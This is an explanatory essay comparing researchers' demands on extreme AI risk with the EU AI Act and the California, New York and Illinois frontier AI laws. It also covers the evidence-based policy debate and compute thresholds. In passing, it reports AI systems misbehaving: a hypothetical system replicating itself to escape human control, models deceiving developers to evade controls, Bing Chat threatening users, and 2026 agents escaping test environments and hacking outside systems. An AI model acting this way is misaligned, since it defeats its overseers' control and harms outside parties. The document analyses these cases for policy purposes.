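# What researchers on extreme AI risks have asked of governments, and how far the law has responded

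## What researchers asked governments to do, and the laws that answer

Frontier AI regulation, the law governing companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, is almost all recent. The European Union enacted its AI Act in 2024, California followed with a narrower statute in 2025, and New York and Illinois completed theirs in 2026. Over roughly the same years, researchers who study the worst outcomes AI might cause published lists of measures that governments lacked. Those lists contain more measures than the statutes do, and on several points they call for a different kind of measure.

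A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Because the set of such models keeps changing, legislators usually identify them by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. California, New York and Illinois set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, and the EU sets it at 10^25.

Extreme risk means the possibility of mass deaths, very large economic damage or lasting loss of human control over AI. The three state laws use a narrower term, catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy over $1 billion of property, in a single incident. Fifty casualties is a low threshold compared with the pandemics and human extinction that the research literature discusses, but the laws count only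 incidents in which the model does one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

Most extreme risks involve either misuse or loss of control, and Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) give examples of both in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. One misuse they fear is a model giving many people the expertise they lack to produce pandemic pathogens. Their example of lost control is an autonomous system that copies its algorithms across server networks around the world, as computer worms do, to avoid human intervention. A system can end up pursuing a goal its developers did not intend, even if nobody means harm, because the reward signal used in training usually captures only part of what they want and the training data never include every situation the system will meet later.

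### The list of needs

The paper began as a preprint in 2023 and appeared in *Science* on 20 May 2024. Its 25 authors include the deep learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They granted that governments had taken useful first steps, but objected that these steps were often voluntary, applied in only some countries, and left out military systems and systems still in development. They called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The rest of the plan consists mainly of policy measures that, in their view, governments need but lack.

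Expert institutions come first because most of the other measures depend on them. Bengio and colleagues wanted national bodies with strong technical staff, the authority to act quickly, and far more funding than almost any current plan would give them. These bodies would also need the means to broker international agreements, because a country that fears losing a race has a reason to regulate its own companies lightly. They would reserve the closest scrutiny for the few systems trained on billion-dollar supercomputers and spare small, predictable models and low-risk academic research from undue bureaucracy.

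Those institutions would need to know what developers are doing. The paper therefore asks for whistleblower protection, incident reporting, registration of key facts about frontier systems and their data sets, and monitoring of both model development and supercomputer use. Registration would cover a system's whole life cycle. This matters because a developer can use a model inside the company before releasing it, or without ever releasing it, and a regulator who looks only at products on the market will miss this internal deployment.

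Many developers already run capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into computers or help make a weapon. The researchers thought it inadequate for companies merely to report the results of voluntary or loosely specified tests shortly before release. They wanted third-party evaluation by auditors independent of the developer, with on-site access from the start of a model's development. These auditors would have white-box access, which would let them examine the model's weights (the numerical parameters set in training) and internal workings, rather than black-box access, which would show them only its answers. They could also fine-tune the model, or train it further, to see what it could then do.

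An evaluation can show that a model has a dangerous capability, but even a good one cannot reliably show that the capability is absent, since it may appear in a slightly different setting or after some additional training. Bengio and colleagues concluded that developers should carry the burden of proof by making a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe in a particular use. Makers of aircraft, medical devices and defence software already produce such documents. Governments would set the acceptable level of risk, employ experts to examine the argument, and hold the developer liable if its claims later proved false. Bengio and colleagues also argued that people who disagree about how powerful AI will become can still agree on this approach, because a weak system is easy to show safe.

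The list includes liability as a separate need. Legislators and regulators would clarify how existing law applies and hold developers and owners liable for harms they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. These would include harms that foreseeably follow from releasing a powerful system whose behaviour nobody can predict, so a developer could not use the system's unpredictability as an excuse.

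The researchers' heaviest demands concern exceptionally capable models, which did not exist in 2024 and may not exist yet. They asked governments to be ready to license the development of such models, restrict how much autonomy AI has in important social roles, halt development and deployment when worrying capabilities appear, and require information security strong enough to withstand hackers working for a state. They wanted governments to build this capacity now so that it would be available when needed, not to use all of these powers at once.

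Finally, the researchers asked for rules that adjust to AI progress without new legislation. Strict requirements would take effect automatically if a model reached a specified capability milestone, and would relax if progress slowed. Until such laws were ready, they wanted companies to publish "if-then" commitments stating which safety measures they would take if their models crossed particular red lines. Documents of this kind, now called safety frameworks, describe how a developer assesses severe risks and what it will do at given levels of danger.

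The automatic trigger is a clever answer to disagreement about timelines, since sceptics who expect slow progress should also expect the strict rules to stay inactive. But it depends on the same tests whose weakness the paper describes. If an evaluation misses a capability that should trigger the rules, they won't take effect. The paper's remedy is to leave large safety margins, which means acting before a model has clearly reached the danger point. Critics can reasonably reply that wide margins reopen the dispute over acting ahead of the evidence.

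Other proposals overlap with this one. In July 2023, Markus Anderljung and colleagues had already proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and enforcement that might extend to licensing, in *Frontier AI Regulation*. A report commissioned by California's governor and published in June 2025 put more weight on transparency, partly to improve the evidence for later decisions. It also proposed independent testing of models.

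### Five legal texts

The EU AI Act, enacted in June 2024, is a regulation, so it binds companies directly in every member state. Its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI apply to systemic-risk models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and the European Commission can designate others. Developers based outside Europe must also meet these duties when they place such a model on the EU market. As adopted, the Act set August 2025 for the start of the duties and August 2026 for the start of the Commission's power to fine developers who breach them. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models describes one way to comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a developer signs. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI texts by the Center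 for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, finds that the EU regime covers a wider range of models and harms than any of the state laws.

California's first attempt, Senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047, would have put obligations on developers, providers of computing power and auditors. It also included a "kill switch", a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 after strong opposition from industry. Since then it has served mostly as a warning to other legislators. According to CSIS, none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains the shutdown requirement.

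Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state statute specifically on frontier AI safety and transparency. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and places more duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, or face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

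Accounts differ on when SB 53 began to apply. The enacted text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI legislation, sets no general starting date, so the usual rule applies. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) explains that most California bills take effect on 1 January of the year after the governor signs them, which for SB 53 was 1 January 2026. The statute also mentions 1 January 2027, but that date applies to the first annual reports that state offices must produce.

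New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, has two versions, which may be why descriptions of it conflict. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes, which legislators introduced in January 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amending bill became law on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). It replaced the original's central article with one closely modelled on California's statute.

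That amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate even partly in the state. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is an imminent danger. California normally allows 15 days, but also requires a report within 24 hours in emergencies. Unlike California's law, the New York act has no whistleblower section.

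Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as the other two states' laws. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), identifies a required yearly audit by an independent third party as its main difference from them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives its effective date as 1 January 2027, but large developers do not have to publish a framework or submit to audits until 1 January 2028.

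The EU Act requires reports of "serious incidents", which mostly means harm already done. The three states require reports of "critical safety incidents". Three of the four kinds also require actual harm, such as an injury after someone steals a model's weights. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Because this kind does not require harm, it is the only one that can include a near miss, an event that reveals a dangerous failure without causing the harm it could have caused.

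The state laws mainly regulate process, meaning how developers work and what they document, rather than setting substantive limits on what a company may build or release. This approach was politically easier because it built on what companies already did. Legislators in both California and New York wrote in their findings that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, and the statutes make that practice mandatory. CSIS likewise observes that, across the wider set of bills, modest proposals that mirror industry practice have passed while the most demanding ones have not. Making the practice mandatory still matters, because a company can abandon a voluntary promise whenever a competitor does. But a law built on existing practice is unlikely to cover the measures on the 2024 list that no company was already taking.

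The United States has no federal frontier AI statute. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was hard to reach and that President Donald Trump remained opposed to regulation. The November midterm elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January, but *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) still treats a federal standard as a possibility for the new Congress.

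The executive branch has intervened even though no federal statute specifies in advance what an AI developer must do. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and the White House briefly considered a government review of such models before release. In June it issued an order that set up only a voluntary scheme, under which companies can give the government early access to their models. That same month, CSIS reports, the government used an export control directive to block non-US citizens from accessing Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. Federal officials can evidently intervene forcefully under older powers.

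A future federal law could also weaken state laws. The White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026 favour a light national framework that would preempt, or displace, state law. California's SB 53 already provides that it will not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it.

### Three degrees of meeting a need

Counting the topics that appear in both researchers' demands and statutes overstates how much has changed, because there are three degrees of response to a demand. At the lowest, the measure appears in a legal text. At the next, it is a binding duty on the developer, which the state can penalise the developer for breaching, rather than guidance or a voluntary commitment. At the highest, developers perform the duty, someone outside the company checks that they have, and officials act on failures.

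SB 53 mentions outside assessment but does not require it. A large developer's framework must describe the company's approach to using third parties, and its report on each new model must summarise how far outside evaluators took part. A company that used none can comply by reporting that. However, SB 53 also penalises a large developer for failing to follow its own framework. If a company says in its framework that outsiders will test every model, that promise becomes enforceable, at least until the company revises the document and publishes its reasons.

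Illinois makes the audit itself mandatory for large developers. A first violation can cost a company as much as $1 million, and each later one as much as $3 million. The requirement begins in 2028, so as of December 2026 it has produced no audits. Developers will have to publish each audit report, with redactions, and send copies to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The law's effect will depend largely on whether those offices have staff who can tell a thorough audit from a superficial one, and on whether the attorney general is willing to sue.

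Illinois could enforce its audit rule perfectly and still not meet most of Bengio and colleagues' request on auditing. The Illinois auditor checks whether a company has met the law's requirements on frameworks and disclosure. Bengio and colleagues wanted auditors inside the company from the start of development, testing the model itself with access to its weights.

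## Whether to legislate before the evidence of harm is in

In 2024, some politicians, investors and academics argued that governments needed stronger evidence of harm before they regulated advanced AI. Researchers on extreme risks mostly feared that waiting for such evidence could mean waiting for a disaster. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that an early law may entrench measures that do not work, but a late one may leave people exposed to serious risks.

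Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, offer a way around the dilemma. All three are AI researchers, and Krueger was also one of the 25 authors of the 2024 list of policy needs. Combined with that earlier paper, their case for acting early runs roughly as follows:

1. The worst harms from AI may come without warning, and some would be irreversible.
2. Developers hold most of the evidence about these harms and gain little by disclosing it.
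3. Duties to document and report cost developers little, and they produce evidence that governments would otherwise lack.
4. Governments should therefore impose these duties first, and use what they learn to decide whether stricter rules are necessary.

### Process and substantive regulation

The argument depends on the distinction Casper and colleagues draw between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation.

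Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. If a government bans a type of model and turns out to be wrong about the danger, people lose a useful product and may be no safer. The researchers conclude that a lack of evidence is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. If a government wrongly requires a developer to register a model, the developer fills in some unnecessary forms, and officials still learn something about the industry.

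They list 15 goals for rules of this kind. Most are duties to document something, such as a model's intended uses, its risks or the developer's security measures. Others concern who sees the documents. Regulators would get the full text, the public would get a redacted version, and courts could compare a developer's records with those of its competitors. The goals are modest. For example, developers would have to document whether and how they can shut down a model, while SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required them to be able to do so.

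The boundary is less clear in practice. Casper and colleagues count third-party risk assessment as a documentation duty, but a developer can't document an outside assessment without finding an assessor and giving them access. A process rule can also limit what a company may release. Under SB 53, for instance, a large developer that promises in its safety framework to withhold any model with a certain capability has to keep that promise.

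### A high evidentiary standard

Five days before the veto of SB 1047, 17 academics published the best-known statement of the opposing view, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy, the evidence of the risks should meet a high standard, and warned that major legislation might otherwise do more harm than good.

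They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what existing technologies such as search engines already make possible. For example, if a model gives a would-be poisoner only instructions that anyone can find online, its marginal risk is small, even if the instructions look alarming. This is a sensible test for a proposed ban, but it is harder to apply to future models. Casper and colleagues point out that forecasts of marginal risk will always be somewhat speculative. Measuring it well also requires information about the models that outsiders often lack.

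Bommasani and colleagues recognised this. They supported greater transparency, thought a registry of capable models might help, and called for a system to report harmful events after release. They also proposed a blueprint that would match possible developments, such as a specific dangerous capability, with policy responses experts had considered in advance. This is close to the automatic triggers Bengio and colleagues had asked for a few months earlier.

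So the two camps disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Casper and colleagues mainly object that the proposals are vague, particularly about what regulators should do, and that others could use them to justify delay, as tobacco and fossil fuel companies once used calls for more research. They also object that five of the article's 17 authors had industry ties that it did not list. That is a fair complaint about disclosure, but it doesn't affect whether the standard is right. More importantly, Bommasani and colleagues never define "highly committal". If the phrase covers only substantive rules, they could support most of the 15 goals without contradicting themselves.

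### Harm without warning

Engineering disasters often follow a long run of success. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it was lost in 1986. Those successes contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings before the tenth launch. An AI model with a clean record may likewise not yet have been used in the conditions that would make it fail.

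A government with limited time and money will want to know how likely an AI disaster is, not only that one is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody can estimate this reliably enough to guide policy. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but there are no comparable past cases of human extinction caused by AI. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they understand the physics and have observed thousands of small impacts, but they have no comparable theory for predicting AI progress and how well people will govern it.

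Estimates of the risk rest on personal judgement and vary widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median specialist forecaster put it at 0.38%. Estimates varied even more within each group.

A forecaster's track record can't settle the matter either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability. The other does too, except that she reports 1% for anything less likely than that, so she would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Because few events fall below 1%, and the scoring penalty on each is tiny, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would outscore her under one common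 scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

This is a strong objection to policies that make sense only if the risk is high, such as restrictions on AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But they also say that such restrictions would probably increase existential risk. A reader replied under their essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident about which policies raise it.

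*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that licensing would concentrate the market in a few companies, and that a flaw in one widely used model could then expose every product that depends on it. That mechanism is plausible, but it doesn't show that this danger outweighs the ones licensing might prevent.

The case for documentation does not depend on such an estimate, since duties that impose little burden can be worthwhile even if the risk is small. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise recommend policies that would help even if existential risk were negligible. In their later essay, these include transparency requirements, reporting of harmful events and whistleblower protection.

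The first premise therefore holds in a weak form, since severe, irreversible harm is possible but nobody can say how probable it is. But records and incident reports help only if a disaster is preceded by signs, such as a worrying test result or a minor failure, that people outside the company would not otherwise see. A disaster without warning would leave nothing to record beforehand. To guard against one, governments would need rules that restrict dangerous models in advance, and the objection about unreliable probabilities applies fully to those rules.

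### Who holds the evidence

In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a search assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on its cause. A report could have helped every other developer but would have embarrassed Microsoft.

Legal risk gives companies another reason to stay silent about risks. A developer that investigates a danger thoroughly can end up in a worse legal position than one that doesn't, because an opponent can use its documents in court. Lawyers therefore commonly warn firms against putting design hazards in writing. Casper and colleagues cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a 1981 appeal decision, as a precedent for companies losing cases after discussing risks internally.

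Events in 2026 support this premise. After OpenAI's models compromised another AI company's systems during a security test, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026). *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) says that OpenAI seems to have known about a separate incident for many months before it became public.

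However, a developer cannot report an incident it has not discovered, so a reporting duty will produce evidence of such incidents only if it also leads developers to look for them.

Frontier developers don't hold all the evidence, either. Matias and Zhang were more concerned about an experiment at the University of Toronto, where researchers showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The researchers could do this because anyone can download those models. The premise that developers hold the evidence is convincing for the most capable closed models, which only their developers can examine fully, but much weaker for publicly available ones.

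### What disclosure costs

Casper and colleagues argue that documentation places little burden on companies. It is generally a far lighter burden than substantive regulation, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to some of the most demanding practices, such as risk assessments. Both points are reasonable, but Casper and colleagues do not estimate the staff time or money involved. Bommasani and colleagues thought the right balance between useful disclosure and overhead still needed study.

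If developers already do the work, as the second argument assumes, a law places little burden on them but also produces less new evidence. Its benefit would have to come from raising the standard at companies that do less, and from making it harder for the others to stop or to publish only favorable results.

Disclosure duties can also backfire. Engineers who expect a regulator or a plaintiff to read their risk assessment may write a less candid one. Casper and colleagues would address this by combining mandatory documentation with outside scrutiny, so that a developer with thin records looks negligent beside its competitors. This could work only if courts or regulators make the comparison. Detailed descriptions of security measures could help attackers too, so the proposal asks only for high-level information that would not compromise security.

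Some companies will worry that documentation could lead to stricter rules and more lawsuits. Casper and colleagues concede that this sometimes happens and harms industry interests. But they argue that legislators who later impose stricter rules will do so because the information persuaded them, and that a democratic society should not need protection from information about the products it uses. This is a good reply to the worry about legislation, but it is less reassuring to a company that faces a lawsuit over its own honest records.

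The claim that the duties cost little is probably true for the largest developers, since building a frontier model costs far more, but nobody in this debate has demonstrated it. Whether the duties produce much evidence will depend on how well governments enforce them.

### Why Newsom vetoed SB 1047

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected to the design of the bill but agreed with its author, Senator Scott Wiener, that California must not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He also rejected the view that there was no problem to solve.

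SB 1047 selected models by the cost and amount of computation that went into them. Newsom thought that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that a law that left them out could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of how people would use it. He wrote that any law should draw on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities, but did not explain what that would involve or how much evidence would be enough.

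Wiener replied, in a press release from California Senate District 11, that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He also rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis. He had a point about the contradiction, since covering small models as well would have meant regulating many more companies. Newsom's complaint about context is harder to dismiss, although it fits some risks better than others. The setting matters a great deal when a model helps decide who gets a loan, but much less when someone steals a model that can help build a weapon.

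It is also debatable how much of SB 1047 was substantive regulation. Besides the shutdown requirement, the bill would have made developers submit safety plans to the attorney general, who could have held them liable if models under their direct control caused harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, summarised the required safeguards as mostly having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it. On that reading, the bill was largely process regulation, with a few substantive requirements that attracted much of the opposition.

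A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also selects models by training compute, so he evidently did not object to that method in every law. Casper and colleagues' defence of compute thresholds offers one explanation. A threshold that catches the wrong models can do damage if the law restricts those models, but it mainly creates extra paperwork if the law only requires documents. They add that compute or cost may be the only workable measure until government agencies can evaluate the risks themselves. SB 53's milder requirements probably mattered too.

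### How far experts agree

Two surveys give some idea of how widely researchers share these views. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) invited 303 experts to judge 27 measures, and 76 experts (25%) responded. The respondents specialised in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They said whether they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce risk in each of four areas: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, weapons and public health threats, and harmful bias. The percentages below run from the area with the least agreement to the one with the most.

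| Measure | Experts who agreed it would reduce risk |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70–86% |
| Third-party audits of models before release | 62–87% |
| Outside assessment of a company's testing | 63–83% |
| Whistleblower protection | 66–75% |
| Red lines that trigger an immediate halt | 51–78% |

Measures that would produce information did well in the survey, which fits the case for starting with them. But most respondents also supported a substantive measure, red lines that would stop development or deployment. Rishi Bommasani, lead author of the call for a high evidentiary standard, also co-wrote the survey, which is another sign that the two camps overlap.

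The survey is weaker evidence than it looks from the percentages. Uuk and colleagues asked respondents to assume that the law required every measure, that companies carried it out well and that a capable regulator supervised them, which rules out most of the ways a law can fail. They drew their list of measures partly from earlier expert recommendations. Only 7.9% of respondents worked in industry, compared with 17.2% of those invited, so the people who would have to implement the measures had little say. Several experts raised practical problems in written comments, including the difficulty of keeping auditors independent and the risk that incident reports would overwhelm whoever received them.

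*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a larger survey, asked experts about the risks themselves. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing other participants' anonymous ratings and reasons. Of the 272 participants, who came from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Participants rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each one.

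If governments and companies continued their existing practices, the experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance, on average, of causing a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in financial losses. With "pragmatic mitigations", five risks remained above 10%. The highest estimate, for dangerous AI capabilities, fell from 21.5% to 12%. The experts assigned most responsibility for addressing the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies such as governments and regulators.

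These figures do not show that experts agree on particular laws. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which mitigations would work, and they described the "pragmatic" scenario so briefly that different experts may have imagined quite different policies. They also acknowledge that the percentages summarise beliefs and are not calibrated forecasts, and that volunteers for such surveys may be unusually worried. Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should ignore such aggregated estimates altogether. That seems too strong, because a government benefits from knowing that concern extends well beyond a small group, though it should not use the 12% in a cost-benefit calculation.

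### After the agent incidents of 2026

When Casper and colleagues published their argument in early 2025, critics could still call loss of control hypothetical. In 2026, AI agents broke out of test environments and attacked outside systems. Kapoor and Narayanan then revised some of their views in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026). They now thought they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test models, before any wide release, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

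That second admission weakens the case for waiting, because a government can more comfortably delay if it expects developers to take obvious safety measures in the meantime. Kapoor and Narayanan believe that known control methods would have prevented the most prominent incident, in which hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. They now favour holding companies liable for what their agents do, and want standards for how AI companies govern themselves. Even by a fairly demanding standard, there is now enough evidence to justify a substantive duty to contain agents during tests.

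Their broader outlook has not changed. They argue that the incidents support their expectation of gradual progress, because the agents' behaviour was discovered while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. This is some evidence that warnings come before disasters, but it is limited because any agent that hid its activity well would be missing from the record.

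The incidents also don't help anyone estimate the chance of extinction, and they don't settle whether governments should license AI development. They involved computer systems, so they reveal little about whether AI would help someone make a biological weapon. Narayanan and Kapoor argued earlier that restricting access to dangerous materials and equipment protects people from bioterrorists whether or not the attackers use AI, and that argument still needs an answer.

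## Which models the laws cover, and from what moment

Bengio and colleagues wanted regulators to watch a few of the most capable systems closely, from the moment a company begins developing them. That is hard to write into law, because nobody knows how capable a model will be until someone has trained it. The EU and the three American states therefore start from training compute, which a developer has to plan in advance.

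### The thresholds

| Test | Where | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^23 FLOP, and the model generates language, or images or video from text | EU | Technical documentation, copyright policy |
| More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | EU | Model evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| More than 10^26 FLOP | California, New York, Illinois | Basic public report on each new model, incident reports |
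| More than 10^26 FLOP, and over $500 million in annual revenue | California, New York, Illinois | Safety framework, risk summaries, reports on internal use |

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the EU tests work. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they do not bind developers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

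The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, for example with benchmark results showing that its model is well behind the most advanced ones. The developer has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the European Commission decides. It can't rebut the presumption by citing its safeguards, because the Commission reasons that well-managed risks still need to be managed.

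The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. After six months, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

The state laws grant no such power. According to CSIS, an abandoned provision of California's SB 53 would have had the attorney general report to the legislature if smaller developers, or those well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk. Extending the law to those developers would still have required a further statute.

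A frontier developer below the revenue threshold has only light duties. Under the California text in AGORA, it must report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses. In New York these duties have little force because the penalty clause in the State Senate's text mentions only large developers.

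### A worked example

Engineers often estimate the training compute of a language model, C, with a rule of thumb:

C = 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text the model trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations each parameter takes part in for each token, about two when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training algorithm works out how to adjust the parameters.

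For a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, this gives:

C = 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is almost four times the EU threshold but less than half the American one. The developer would have to notify the Commission and meet the duties for systemic-risk models, but the three state laws would not apply to this model. To exceed 10^26 FLOP, the developer would have to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens, or use another 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train it further.

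### Hard cases

**Distilled models.** In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, giving it much of the larger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. Training a distilled model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take only 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP by the same formula, which is below both thresholds.

The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of its large pretraining run as part of that model's life cycle, and lists distillation among the techniques that make a narrower definition unworkable. A company that distils its own systemic-risk model therefore probably can't present the result as a new, unregulated one. But this reasoning does not obviously extend to a rival that trains a small model on answers from someone else's.

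According to CSIS, an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute, probably because of concern about DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model released in January 2025. Legislators later removed this provision. CSIS points out that it would not have covered small, powerful models that developers had built with other techniques.

**Fine-tuned models.** Many companies fine-tune a model built by someone else, which means they train it a little further. The European Commission regards such a company as the provider of the modified model if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 405-billion-parameter model, that threshold is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or 5.2 trillion additional tokens. A company that fine-tunes it on a billion tokens would use about one five-thousandth of that.

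The Commission admits that few modifications currently meet this test. It defends the high threshold partly by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risks. This implies that the original provider should anticipate smaller changes, which is sensible for ordinary customisation. But compute is a poor guide to how dangerous a modification is, because a small amount of fine-tuning can undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests.

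California and New York count fine-tuning towards the 10^26 total, but they define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power on the model. A company that downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it with little computing power therefore probably has no duties under either law, even if it releases the result. The Illinois General Assembly worded its definition slightly differently, so this is less certain there.

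Developers now do a lot of training after the initial run, called pretraining. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards its successes. This later training counts toward both thresholds, because the EU counts cumulative training compute and the state laws expressly mention reinforcement learning. A model can therefore cross a threshold months after its developer finished pretraining it.

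Computation at run time doesn't count towards the 10^25 or 10^26 thresholds, because it isn't training. Yet a developer can often get better results by letting a model reason for longer, or by having it make many attempts and keeping the best one. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a company could use about 10^25 FLOP to generate 12 trillion tokens with the 405-billion-parameter model without moving it any closer to the American threshold. In the EU, the Commission could designate a model that becomes much more capable in this way as posing systemic risk. Developers that follow the Code of Practice must also reassess models already in the systemic-risk class when run-time compute increases enough.

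Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. The EU AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from some paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk. The Act's threshold for systemic risk doesn't depend on the developer's revenue, so a small company that releases such a model has the same core duties to assess and reduce risk as a large one.

In the three states, a company with less than $500 million in revenue can publish the weights of a model trained with 10^27 FLOP without writing a safety framework. California's legislators knew about this gap. They wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but wrote in their findings that such companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation may then be needed.

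Revenue is easy to check. The test also includes affiliates, so a rich parent company can't avoid the law by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. But revenue doesn't measure how much a company can spend, and a start-up that has raised billions from investors but has nothing to sell would count as small. New York originally used compute to identify large developers and switched to revenue to match California, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains. A pending Michigan bill would use spending instead, covering a developer that has spent over $5 million on a model's compute and over $100 million on compute for all its models in the previous year.

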